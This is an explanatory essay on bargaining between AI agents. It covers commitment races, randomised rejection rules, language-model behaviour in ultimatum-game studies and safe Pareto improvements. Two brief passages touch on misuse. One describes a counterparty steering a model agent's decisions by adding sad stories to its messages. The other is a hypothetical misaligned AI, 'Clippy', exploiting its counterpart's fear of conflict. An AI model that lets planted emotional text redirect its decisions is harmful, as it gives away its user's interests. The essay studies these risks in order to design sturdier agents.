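DiGiovanni's main objection is that a rule deters only counterparties that take it into account, and counterparties may have good reasons not to. He criticises a strategy he calls the Fair Policy, in which an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair demands more often the more unfair they are, as the randomised rule does. He argues that this would solve bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopted it or if counterparties chose their own policies in response to it, and he finds neither assumption plausible.

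DiGiovanni disputes the case for widespread adoption, which is that capable agents will all come to reason about bargaining in the same way. If they did, an agent could treat its own decision to be fair as settling what its counterparties decide. But he argues that agents may have to bargain over something important before they become that capable. Even agents that use the same decision theory can describe the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. He also doesn't expect one method to work best everywhere, because a method's success depends on the counterparties it meets, and agents with different histories will have met different ones.

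The remaining assumption is that counterparties will best-respond, which the agent itself doesn't do. When a proposer is committed to offering 1 dollar, the best response is to accept, but the agent refuses almost half the time to discourage others from exploiting it. The same reasoning seems to justify firmness in a proposer. A proposer that expects many agents to give in to a fixed demand has a reason to set a high one and not adjust it to any agent's rule.

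Theorists call the result a *commitment race*. Each side wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, because a side that learns first may have to adapt. If both succeed, their commitments may be incompatible. In the earlier game of Chicken, where each driver loses 100 in a crash, going straight is the better choice only for a driver who is more than 95% sure that the other will swerve. Two drivers who are each 96% sure will both go straight and crash. If each lost only 10 in a crash, being 64% sure would be enough, so a race is more dangerous when one or both sides think they can withstand the conflict.

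Some theorists hope that agents can avoid this by being *updateless*, which means following the policy that would have looked best before they learned anything that weakens their position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't thought of an obvious compromise. But two updateless agents would deliberately disregard each other's demands, so they would be in the same position as the two drivers. They may also start with different beliefs about how likely the other is to yield.

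He raises a related problem for the 2013 procedure of shrinking the deal when two sides disagree about fairness. In his example, a misaligned AI called Clippy faces an aligned one called Friendly, and Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand. But to check that promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is much harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

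### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky has responded to worries about commitment races by arguing that commitment gains nothing against a sensible agent. If a responder insists on 6 dollars out of 10, he would offer 6 slightly less than five times in six, so the responder would do no better than if it had asked for 5. This holds on average for a responder that deals only with agents like him. The policy doesn't help much if the responder fixed its demand because it expected to meet agents that give in more easily, and about one deal in six still fails.

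A reader of DiGiovanni's essay argued that agents don't need to reason alike to avoid greedy demands. An agent might have read the other side's code, or know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni answered that a counterparty committed to a greedy demand can make the same argument, telling the agent to lower its own demand because the agent can see that the counterparty won't move.

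He doesn't think greed will usually win, though. Greedy commitments are riskier than fair ones because they are compatible with the demands of fewer counterparties. He expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating that outcome as assured.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic, at least at first. It argues that agents needn't rush to commit, because they can think as long as they like and avoid looking at the other side's commitment until they have made their own. Each will then probably claim about half, and if the claims add up to slightly more than the whole, the deal can still go through.

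Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x percent, then

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), which gives x = 47.

An overlap of 2 points therefore destroys 6% of the pie. The method works poorly for larger overlaps. If each side claimed 60% and allowed the other 40%, each would end up with 20%, and if each claimed two thirds, nothing would be left.

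Within days, the post's author had found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any counterparty that became a "rock" before it could have foreseen the exception. The exception can't have encouraged such a counterparty to become a rock, so it seems harmless to the agent. But if agents generally reason this way, becoming a rock without thinking about them is a winning strategy again.

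One reader answered that a refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock can no longer decide anything. If unfair bargainers made most of the rocks that agents meet, agents will come to suspect every rock, and the disguise will stop working. The writer thought this might be right but had become less certain that commitment races end fairly.

DiGiovanni's objection is weaker for a shopping agent than for the powerful AI systems he has in mind. A firm can publish its agent's rule long before a particular seller sets a price, a failed negotiation loses only that deal, and sellers who guess wrong can change their prices next week. The objection is much stronger when two parties commit at about the same time and can't undo the conflict that follows. DiGiovanni lists training an AI to follow the Fair Policy "with no other robustness measures" among the decisions that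 are probably bad. Safe Pareto improvements are one possible addition, although he isn't fully satisfied with them either.

### Lenient agents

A greedy commitment earns more than a fair offer when enough agents give in to it. In Yudkowsky's example, most agents accept an offer of $3 70% of the time, so a proposer that keeps $7 averages $4.90 from them. A few lenient agents accept it 90% of the time, so the proposer averages $6.30 from them. If the proposer can't tell the agents apart, offering $3 earns more than offering $5 when more than one in 14 agents is lenient.

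Firm agents can make up for the lenient ones by rejecting more often. Let s be the share of agents that accept everything and y the proposer's offer. To keep the proposer's average below 5 dollars, the firm agents must accept with a probability p such that

p < [5/(10 − y) − s]/(1 − s).

| Offer | No lenient agents | 10% lenient | 25% lenient | 50% lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 81% | 78% | 67% |
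| 3 | 71% | 68% | 62% | 43% |
| 2 | 63% | 58% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 56% | 51% | 41% | 11% |

A few lenient agents hardly change how often the others must reject an offer of 4 dollars to deter it. But when half the agents are lenient, the others have to reject an offer of 1 dollar almost nine times in ten. If more than five in nine agents are lenient, the others can't deter 1-dollar offers even by rejecting all of them.

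Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why people punish low offers so severely. If every firm responder accepted 3 dollars only 45% of the time, the average rate among the Californian students, the offer wouldn't pay until 48% of the population accepted everything. (The students' average already includes any lenient students, so the comparison is rough.)

The firm agents bear the cost, because they turn down more money than the lenient agents when they meet a committed proposer, yet both groups receive the same improved offers. This is the public-good problem described earlier. In a large anonymous market, an agent that serves only its own client does best to accept unfair offers.

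### Counterparties that learn by trial and error

Some counterparties ignore the agent's rule at first, then adjust their offers toward whatever earns them the most. Against these, the size of the penalty matters more than whether there is one. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent accepts a $4 offer 83% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.98, two cents less than from a fair offer. Each $4 offer earns the proposer either $6 or nothing, so a learner would need tens of thousands of offers to notice the two-cent difference. If the agent accepts 79% of the time, a few hundred offers should be enough, and if it accepts half the time, about ten.

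*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) studies learning counterparties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An *extortioner* bases its chance of cooperating on what both players did in the last round. It chooses these chances so that its long-run gain over mutual defection is χ times the other player's gain, whatever the other player does. At χ = 1 the players gain equally, and a larger χ means the extortioner demands a larger share of the gains.

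Against an extortioner that never changes its strategy, the other player earns the most by always cooperating, which also earns the extortioner the most. Chen and Fu looked for *unbending* strategies that make a larger χ reduce the extortioner's own payoff. In one of their examples, the unbending player ensures that its payoff falls short of 3 points by exactly twice as much as the extortioner's does. The table compares this strategy with giving in, and each pair lists the extortioner's average payoff per round first.

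| χ | Other player always cooperates | Other player is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 and 1.59 | 2.11 and 1.22 |

An extortioner that learns from its payoffs will keep raising χ if the other player always cooperates, but will lower it until both get 3 if the other player is unbending. At χ = 3, an unbending player loses about half a point per round compared with giving in, and the extortioner loses three times as much. The player recovers this loss only if the extortioner learns, so it would do better to give in to a fixed extortioner.

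The extortioner also stays ahead of the unbending player at every χ above 1. A counterparty that wants to beat its rival, rather than maximize its own earnings, therefore has no reason to become fairer. Chen and Fu mention experiments in which extortionate players received a bonus for outdoing their partners, and some partners who had resisted eventually gave up.

Which strategies are unbending depends on the payoffs. The strategy Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. It is unbending only in games where a cooperator and a defector together get less than two defectors do. In such games, it can earn more than the extortioner. It isn't unbending with the payoffs in the table.

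Chen and Fu also let the learner use strategies other than extortion. Some unbending strategies led all of these learners to cooperate. Others did so only if the learner started out cooperative enough, and otherwise the learner ended up always defecting. When both players adapted at once, the unbending player could still bring about fairness and cooperation as long as it kept some of its resistance. These results come from mathematical models in which learners follow their payoffs smoothly and have time to find the best reply.

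People resist extortion to some extent without any such calculation. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate strategies earned more than every person they played, but less than the generous strategies. Participants punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, which reduced their own payoffs, and the extortioner's even more.

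Extortion can do better when the other side can see the extorter's rule. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports an experiment with an unequal social dilemma, in which the second player's chance of cooperating worked like an offer in the ultimatum game. When first players could see that chance as well as the outcomes, they cooperated more with moderately extortionate partners. This held only for partners who cooperated more than 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. A counterparty with a mildly unfair demand may therefore gain by publishing its rule, as the agent does.

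## How language-model agents treat unfair offers

Besides the rule its designer chose, an agent that runs on a language model has habits from its training, and it falls back on them when its instructions don't cover an offer. Researchers have studied these habits by having models play the ultimatum game, mostly as responders. Small changes to the set-up had large effects. One model accepted a tenth of the money when its prompt described it as altruistic, but a few examples could make it demand about 40%.

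### Sad and disgusted responders

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emotions change a model's decisions the way they change people's. In human studies, sad responders reject unfair offers more often than happy or neutral responders do, and disgust also raises rejections. Tak and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, splits ranging from slightly to highly unfair and let it write out its reasoning before each decision.

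One method induced emotions through a persona or short story in the prompt that told the model to simulate a feeling. The other added a pattern representing the emotion to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing its next word.

Sadness and disgust both made the model reject unfair offers more often, as they do in people. Tak and colleagues report the change as a standardised effect size, so a designer can see that rejections rose but not how often the model would turn down 3 dollars out of 10.

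Mood is a poor way to make an agent tougher. The randomised rejection rule sets the odds of rejection by what the proposer stands to gain, which has nothing to do with sadness. As a side effect, the same model gave away more money when sad in a game where the other player had no say. The effect of emotional prompts was also hard to adjust, at least in choices between a sure sum and a gamble, where even mild fear stopped the model from ever gambling. Changing the model's activations had smaller, more gradual effects, but they were less reliable.

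If a story in the prompt can change how often an agent refuses offers, a counterparty may be able to do the same by including a sad story in its messages. Tak and colleagues warn that people could choose prompts to push a model towards the decisions they want, though they didn't test this in a negotiation.

Reasoning before answering may make an agent more willing to accept unfair offers. Models that reasoned first had more consistent preferences, and in gambles with known odds Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff. A responder that applied the same rule to a one-time offer would accept any amount above zero. On many tasks, the emotional prompts and patterns had little effect when the model didn't reason first. Designers usually switch reasoning on to improve decisions, so it would be worth testing whether it makes a neutral agent more lenient.

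### Ten rounds with the same partner

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used the game in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* to check whether simulated people bargain like real ones. They gave each language-model agent a profile from the World Values Survey, with details such as country, age, education and social class. In a single round, proposers offered an average of 41.0 out of 100, which is close to what people offer. Responders rejected low offers much more often than high ones.

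Next, 300 pairs played ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. The rejection rate rose through the middle rounds to a peak of 19.0% in round 7, then fell to about 2% by the end.

Guan and colleagues see this as a success because it resembles how people play repeated games and differs from how a purely selfish player would act. But it should worry a designer, because proposers earned more by the end. In the last round, they kept an average of 73 and responders almost never refused, so a proposer earned roughly 72, compared with at most about 60 in the first round.

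The responders rejected too few offers to prevent this. If half is the fair share, the randomised rule would reject an offer of 40 about 17% of the time and an offer of 27 about 32% of the time. The responders' rejection rate peaked at 19.0%, near the bottom of that range, and ended at 2%, far below it. The comparison is rough because the averages don't show which offers the responders rejected.

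The timing of the rejections makes some sense. A responder that rejects 27 in the hope of getting 40 again needs just over two later rounds at 40 to recover its loss, so rejecting is no longer worthwhile near the end if the responder knows when the game will stop. But the rejections in the middle rounds didn't bring average offers back to their starting level. If an agent rejects low offers for a while and then gives in, a patient counterparty learns to keep making them until it does.

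### Greedy, fair and selfless instructions

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave the players characters instead of life histories. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, each played both sides of a bargaining game over $10. The proposer could make another offer after each rejection, for up to five rounds, and both players got nothing if the responder rejected every offer.

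The prompts made each player greedy, fair or selfless, and also varied how the model reasoned. The model answered directly, thought step by step, or used *theory of mind*, which means working out what somebody believes, wants and intends. In the theory-of-mind versions, it described its own mind, the other player's, or both. There were ten games for every combination, or 2,700 in total.

Two fair players always reached a deal, almost always an even split in the first round. The next highest deal rates were 95% for a greedy proposer with a selfless responder and 93.7% for two greedy players. These figures count deals reached within five rounds, so they don't show how often responders rejected an offer of a given size.

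Greedy proposers did better than fair ones, reaching deals that gave them 60 to 64% of the money on average. Even if 6.3% of games end without a deal, as they did between greedy players, a proposer that gets 60% in the rest averages about $5.62, compared with $5 for a fair proposer facing a fair responder. Greedy proposers reached deals less often with fair responders than with greedy ones, perhaps because a model can take "greedy" to mean accepting whatever money is available. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose fair responders always reached a deal with a greedy proposer.

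The greedy proposers were still less greedy than the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues used earlier experiments on people to set a benchmark of at least 70% for a greedy proposer. They suggest that training models to be cooperative may hold them back, but they didn't compare the models with versions that had not had this training. The models did try to follow their instructions, since greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games. (This part of the analysis comes from a correction in October 2026, because the first version had compared some combinations that never occurred.)

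The evidence that theory of mind helps is weaker. Responders that described both players' minds accepted shares closer to the benchmarks than responders that thought step by step, and those that answered directly did worse. Most of the differences between reasoning methods disappeared in a second analysis that accounted for similarities between related games, but the effects of the greedy, fair and selfless instructions largely remained.

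### Moving the acceptance threshold

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had 40 copies of Llama-3.3-70B respond to offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. Without special instructions, the copies began to accept once the offer exceeded 30 tokens. When the prompt described them as altruistic, they accepted even 10.

The researchers then tried two more precise methods. In the first, they put six invented decisions with reasons before the question. They moved the threshold between about 10 and 40 tokens by changing how many of the six were acceptances.

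The second method used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. Fan and colleagues trained it on the model's own acceptances and refusals, then pushed the activations in the direction the probe found. They aimed for thresholds from 30 to 60 tokens. The threshold moved as intended, but each extra push had less effect at the extremes.

The last column of the table shows estimates of how much a proposer could keep if it knew the threshold. The figures are approximate, partly because the threshold is defined as the offer that half the copies accept.

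| Method | Lowest offer accepted | Proposer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | just over 30 | almost 70 |
| Altruistic persona | 10 or less | 90 or more |
| Six examples | about 10 to 40 | 60 to 90 |
| Probe | 30 to 60 (targets) | 40 to 70 |

By this measure, the unmodified model is easy to exploit. It refuses very low offers, but a proposer could keep more than two thirds of the money and still have the offer accepted. A company that gives its purchasing agent a kind, generous persona to make it pleasant to deal with could unknowingly make it accept even lower offers.

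Fan and colleagues describe the trait they were changing as altruism and count every accepted offer as a sign of it. That label is doubtful, since a responder may accept 10 tokens out of self-interest. For bargaining, it is safer to say that the probe found a direction that makes the model more willing to accept offers.

A designer who wants a threshold of exactly half the surplus doesn't need these methods, because ordinary code can apply the rule once the agent has estimated the surplus. Prompts and probes are more useful for judgments that code can't make, such as whether to believe a seller's claim about another buyer.

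### A policy or a memory

Researchers have published results on the ultimatum game for more than forty years, so most models' training data probably includes some of them. A model that offers 41 out of 100 and rejects an offer of 20 may be repeating what people did in those experiments. If so, a designer could learn little from its behaviour about how it will respond to a bad price for a used forklift.

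There is some evidence that models recognise the game. Fan and colleagues examined Llama's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into separate features, which another language model then labels. While Llama processed an offer, the most active features included one for cooperation and competition in game theory and one for offers and counteroffers. A feature for descriptions of research experiments and their participants' tasks ranked lower.

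An active feature doesn't necessarily affect the answer, and the labels may be wrong. Researchers could test for an effect by suppressing the feature and checking whether the threshold moves.

Recall of the usual human answer can't fully explain these results, because the threshold fell from about 30 to 10 or less under the altruistic persona, even though the most active features changed little. It seems more likely that the model has learned the game and predicts how the character in the prompt would play it. This would also explain why the greedy, fair and selfless instructions had such clear effects.

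The less such behaviour depends on the exact prompt, the more reasonable it is to call it a stable policy. Yadav and colleagues report that rewording the templates made no significant difference. In a gambling task, however, Fan and colleagues found that calling the model "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it accept terrible gambles. Guan and colleagues also had models play a trust game, in which one player sends money, the amount is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return. The average amounts differed between models, and Guan and colleagues advise against relying on figures from a single model and language.

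None of these three ultimatum-game experiments varied the size of the sum. Two used 100 units and the other used 10 dollars, so the results don't show whether a model that refuses 20% of 10 dollars would also refuse 20% of 10,000 dollars.

Before deploying an agent, a designer can check whether its behaviour in the ultimatum game predicts its behaviour at work by restating the game as an ordinary sale. For example, if a forklift is worth $9,000 to the firm buying it and $6,000 to its owner, a price of $8,100 gives the firm 30% of the surplus. The prompt can state these values and the price without mentioning proposers, responders or tokens. If the model rejects a 30% share in the game but pays $8,100 for the forklift, its behaviour in the game is a poor guide to its behaviour at work. The designer should then repeat the test with much larger and smaller sums, with written reasoning on and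 off, and with offers from people and from programs.

### Haggling over a price

An ultimatum game tests only one decision. In ordinary bargaining, the agent also has to choose its own offers, react to arguments and remember what a deal is worth to its user.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran negotiations with two language models, 30 for each model in each condition. When the agents negotiated in free conversation, they reached a deal about 97% of the time with one model and 93.3% with the other. When they had to use set message types for offers and acceptances, every negotiation ended in a deal. The researchers first thought the gap was much larger because their software had missed some of the agreements in the free conversations.

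A designer can learn little about the terms from a high agreement rate, since an agent that accepts every first offer also has a rate of 100%. To find out who conceded more, the designer has to compare each final price with the two sides' valuations and record which side moved further from its opening offer.

Language models may concede too soon when bargaining. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that developers train them on human ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and that this may lead an agent to give in or adopt the other side's view of a fair price. They also cite a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues in which models often accepted offers worse than another option open to them, though newer models may do better.

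Knowing the best strategy doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Albayaydh and Zhao also tested both models in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in that auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever others bid. One model did this in every trial and the other in only 3.3%, though its bids were close. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. A small deviation is harmless in that auction, but it can matter more under a randomised rule, where accepting an offer of 4 dollars out of 10 slightly too often makes that offer profitable for the proposer.

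Models can also misjudge what a deal is worth. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Tak and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-4B, which named lower prices as a seller than as a buyer for the same objects. If such an agent would sell a desk for $90 and buy it back for $110, a counterparty could make $20 by buying the desk and selling it back. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have made them reluctant to ask for prices that favour themselves.

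The same model required *less* extra money to accept a longer wait, so its choices made little sense as a measure of patience. A larger version, Qwen3-8B, required more money for longer waits, as one would expect, though it hardly discounted for short ones. In Rubinstein's model of bargaining, patience determines the split, so the user should supply the real cost of a week's delay, and the agent should base its discount factor on that rather than on its own preferences about waiting.

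Aggressive openings worked in Yadav and colleagues' games, where greedy proposers took more than half. Proposers in the ten-round game also gained by lowering their offers, because responders kept accepting them. In both cases the responders had no fixed rule, and the same tactics could leave a proposer worse off against a firm counterparty.

Yadav and colleagues let each model play only against itself, so their games don't show whether stronger models take more from weaker ones. None of the four ultimatum-game studies tested whether a responder gains from an explicit rejection rule that proposers can see. Fan and colleagues' six examples come closest to giving a responder a rule, but the offers in that study came from a fixed list, so refusing could never lead to better ones.

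A proper test would need proposers that adapt, and it should also include committed proposers, which never change their offers. Some responders would follow the randomised rule and publish their odds, others would use a fixed threshold, and the rest would rely on the model's own judgment. The researchers would then compare what each group earned over many deals, including those it lost.

### What people think of an agent that refuses

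An agent that rejects an unfair offer gives up its user's money to punish the other party. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied whether people find this acceptable by collecting ratings from 2,658 adults in two experiments, with samples designed to represent the UK and US populations.

Participants rated how socially appropriate different actions were on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to values from −1 to 1. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the same answer as most others, which gave them a reason to report what they believed the shared norm was rather than their private opinions.

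In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in different ways when the other person couldn't refuse. Either a person chose the split, or a language model chose it on that person's behalf. The researchers expected participants to favor a more generous split when a model chose, but participants rated an even split highest in both cases. They rated the model's choices lower overall, especially when it kept more than half for its user.

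Even an equal split scored about 0.20 lower when it came from a model, almost the same drop as for an offer of £4. This may be partly because people disliked leaving the decision to a machine, however fair the result.

In their second experiment, which is more closely related to punishment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game over 10 units of money. In one version both players were people, in another a model made the offer, and in the third a model decided whether to accept it. They had four hypotheses.

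| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A refusal by a model is less appropriate than one by a person | No significant difference |
| That difference is larger for low offers | No |
| Refusing a model's offer is more appropriate than refusing a person's | Yes, overall |
| That difference is larger for low offers | No, it was larger for high offers |

People therefore didn't seem to object to a machine that enforces fairness, though the evidence is less firm for offers of zero. People rated a model's refusal of a zero offer 0.11 lower than a person's, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 offers. They had planned the sample to detect somewhat larger effects, so they could have missed small ones.

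More surprisingly, people rated refusing high offers (6 to 10 units) as 0.12 to 0.17 more acceptable when the proposer was a model rather than a human. Niszczota and Antoniou think people saw such offers as unfair to the model's own user. If they are right, people expect an agent to protect its user's share as well as to treat the other side decently. Behaviour doesn't always follow this norm, though, since customers of Anthropic's office shop were happy to take goods below cost.

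People could resist low offers from an agent more than the ratings suggest. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two 2025 studies in which people decided for themselves whether to accept offers. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded more from a language model than from a person, and Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject bad offers from an AI. But in a well-known 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people minded low offers less when they came from a computer. People may have become more likely to see intent behind a machine's offer, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

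The participants judged refusals that cost them nothing, so their ratings don't show what users want from their own agents. Someone can think it right for an agent to turn down 3 dollars and still want their own agent to take it. A survey meant to inform designers would state what each refusal is likely to cost the participants, then ask which rule they would choose for their next purchase.

### What the user should decide beforehand

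The user should make the main decisions before the agent starts bargaining, because the counterparty's messages and the agent's persona can later affect its judgment.

The first decision is the reservation value, which has to include the cost of having no deal. The firm in the forklift example would pay up to $9,000. If it needs a forklift tomorrow and failed talks would mean spending an extra $1,000 on a rental, it would pay up to $10,000. This raises the even-split price from $7,500 to $8,000. An agent that doesn't know about the rental will judge an $8,000 price unfair and refuse it about a quarter of the time.

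The user also has to choose a standard of fairness, or accept the designer's choice, and then decide how much the agent may lose by refusing. Compared with accepting every offer that beats no deal, a fixed threshold can cost the user almost half the surplus each time it rejects an offer. Under the randomised rule, if the surplus is 10 dollars, the fair share is half and the proposer gets nothing without a deal, the average loss on an offer of y dollars is

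y × (1 − 5/(10 − y)).

The user's average loss from the rule is largest at an offer of about $2.93, where it is 86 cents, or about 8.6% of the surplus, plus a little more for the safety margin. For the forklift, that is about $257 per unfair offer. A firm that expects 20 such offers a year should be prepared to lose up to about $5,150 a year, before counting any gain from better offers.

Individual losses can be far larger than the average. If the owner asks $7,600, the agent refuses only about 6% of the time, but the firm loses a $1,400 gain each time it does. Users who can't afford that loss on an important purchase should tell the agent not to punish at all on that purchase, and should keep the exception private.

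Limiting the loss on each deal can make the punishment rule ineffective. Suppose the firm forbids its agent to give up more than $1,000 by refusing an offer. The agent then has to accept any price below $8,000, because at those prices the firm gains more than $1,000. An owner who knows this can ask $7,999 and gain almost $2,000, instead of the $1,500 from a fair deal.

A budget for the whole year avoids this problem, since the agent can still refuse any single offer. But it creates another if the agent accepts everything once the budget runs out, because a counterparty that loses little from each refusal can keep making unfair offers until then. When the budget runs out, the agent should instead hand the decision to the user. It should not reveal how much of the budget is left.

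The user should know that refusing an unfair offer may benefit later buyers more than the user who loses the deal, especially if that user is buying a single used car. A supplier that switches punishment on by default should explain this and let the user switch it off.

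## Reducing what is lost when bargaining fails

Users would have less reason to switch punishment off if each refusal cost them less. Under the randomised rejection rule, an offer of 4 dollars out of 10 earns the proposer about 5 dollars on average and the responder 3.33, so together they lose 1.67. The proposer loses 1 dollar of this, which makes the low offer unprofitable, while the responder loses the other 67 cents without adding to the deterrent.

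### What a milder failure saves

Suppose the forklift owner asks $7,800, which gives the firm 40% of the $3,000 surplus. If the agent refuses, the two sides could still agree on a short rental that gains each of them $600, the equivalent of 2 dollars out of 10. A refusal now costs the proposer less, so the agent has to refuse more often to keep the same deterrent. The limit on its acceptance rate falls from 5/6, or 83%, to

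(5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 75%.

If the agent kept accepting 83% of the time, a proposer offering $4 would average $5.33, more than it gets from a fair offer.

The table shows how different fallbacks affect the outcome of a 4-dollar offer. In every case, the fair share is 5 dollars and the proposer averages 5 dollars, ignoring the small safety margin.

| Proposer gets after a refusal | Responder gets after a refusal | Limit on acceptance | Responder's average | Lost by both together |
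|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83% | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 75% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 4 | 83% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The rental saves only 17 cents per 10 dollars, because the agent has to refuse more deals. A fallback that helps only the proposer increases the waste. The best kind protects the responder and leaves the proposer's loss as it was. (If the fallback favours one side, some standards of fairness would also change the fair share, so the last two rows apply only if both sides keep measuring from the original disagreement point.)

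### Changes that leave nobody worse off

With the odds adjusted to 75%, the proposer does as well as before and the responder does better. This is almost a safe Pareto improvement, but it assumes that the responder was already using the randomised rule, and a safe Pareto improvement must leave every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They consider people who each send a representative to play a game. Each person trusts their representative's skill but can't put probabilities on how the representatives will play. By default, each person would tell their representative to play as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether other instructions could leave everyone at least as well off as under the default, however the representatives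 play.

In the main examples in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), each party makes the same demands as before, and only the damage from incompatible demands is smaller. The agenda describes this as an advantage, in addition to not needing a shared standard of fairness.

One such change is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they work out how a fight would have gone and accept that result without fighting. Suppose two firms dispute $100,000, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. If the first firm has a 60% chance of winning, a trial leaves the firms with $40,000 and $20,000 on average. If they draw lots with the same odds, they average $60,000 and $40,000, but they first have to agree on the 60% figure.

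A *surrogate goal* is a goal added to an agent so that the other side has something harmless to threaten. In the earlier car example, the buyer threatened to do $1,000 of damage with bogus complaints unless the seller dropped its price from $6,500 to $6,000. Filing the complaints would cost the buyer $50 in staff time. Suppose the seller gives its agent a new goal, such as preventing the buyer from posting a certain string of digits online, and makes the agent give in to threats to post the digits as often as it gives in to threats of complaints. If posting costs the buyer only $49, the buyer does slightly better by threatening to post. If talks then fail, the buyer posts the digits and the seller's business is unharmed.

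Surrogate goals fit well with the randomised rule, because the odds depend on what the threatening party would lose. With the buyer's cost at $50, the seller's agent can give in at most

(1,500 + 50)/(2,000 + 50) = 76%

of the time. Refusing the remaining 24% of threats costs the seller an average of $244 in damage from real complaints and nothing from posted digits. The buyer's incentives barely change. DiGiovanni notes that the agent doesn't need new values for this, as long as it reliably responds to the harmless threat as it would to the real one. If the buyer might doubt that, the seller can choose a harmless threat that is cheaper still for the buyer to carry out.

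### Renegotiation in a small game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can read each other's programs. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's user and 1 to the second's. Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both users get nothing.

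Let q be the chance that the other assistant gives way. An assistant that insists on its own favourite slot earns 3q on average. One that gives way and names the other's favourite earns 1 − q, because they also miss each other if both give way. So insisting is better whenever q is above a quarter. If each assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will give way, both insist and they don't meet.

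*Renegotiation* adds a second stage to each assistant's program:

1. The program keeps the original strategy as its default and checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, the default applies.
2. If both renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would lead to.
3. If that result is wasteful, each proposes a result that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise the default result stands.

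If both assistants insist and then propose slot 3, the users meet and get 1 each instead of nothing. But one assistant might propose slot 3 while the other proposes a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 on average to each user. These proposals don't match, so the assistants have a new bargaining problem.

### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid much of this problem by letting each program propose a set of acceptable results. A rule known to both programs then picks a result that is in both sets and can't be improved for one side without hurting the other.

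In the construction behind the main theorem, each program adds certain results to those it would have accepted anyway. The first assistant adds every result that gives the other user exactly 1 and its own user at least 1. These results are slot 3, slot 1 and the lotteries between them. The second assistant adds slot 3, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Both assistants add slot 3, so each user gets at least 1, which is what they would have got if their assistant had given in completely.

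Adding these results is safe for the first assistant because none of them gives the other user more than the 1 it could get by conceding. If the first assistant also accepted the coin toss, a counterpart that would have settled for slot 1 could remove slot 1 from its set and get 2 instead. The additions must also depend on the other program, because offering slot 3 to every counterpart could help against a stubborn one but lead to a worse result against a flexible one.

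The same construction works in other games, where it guarantees each party at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. With two parties, neither does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand.

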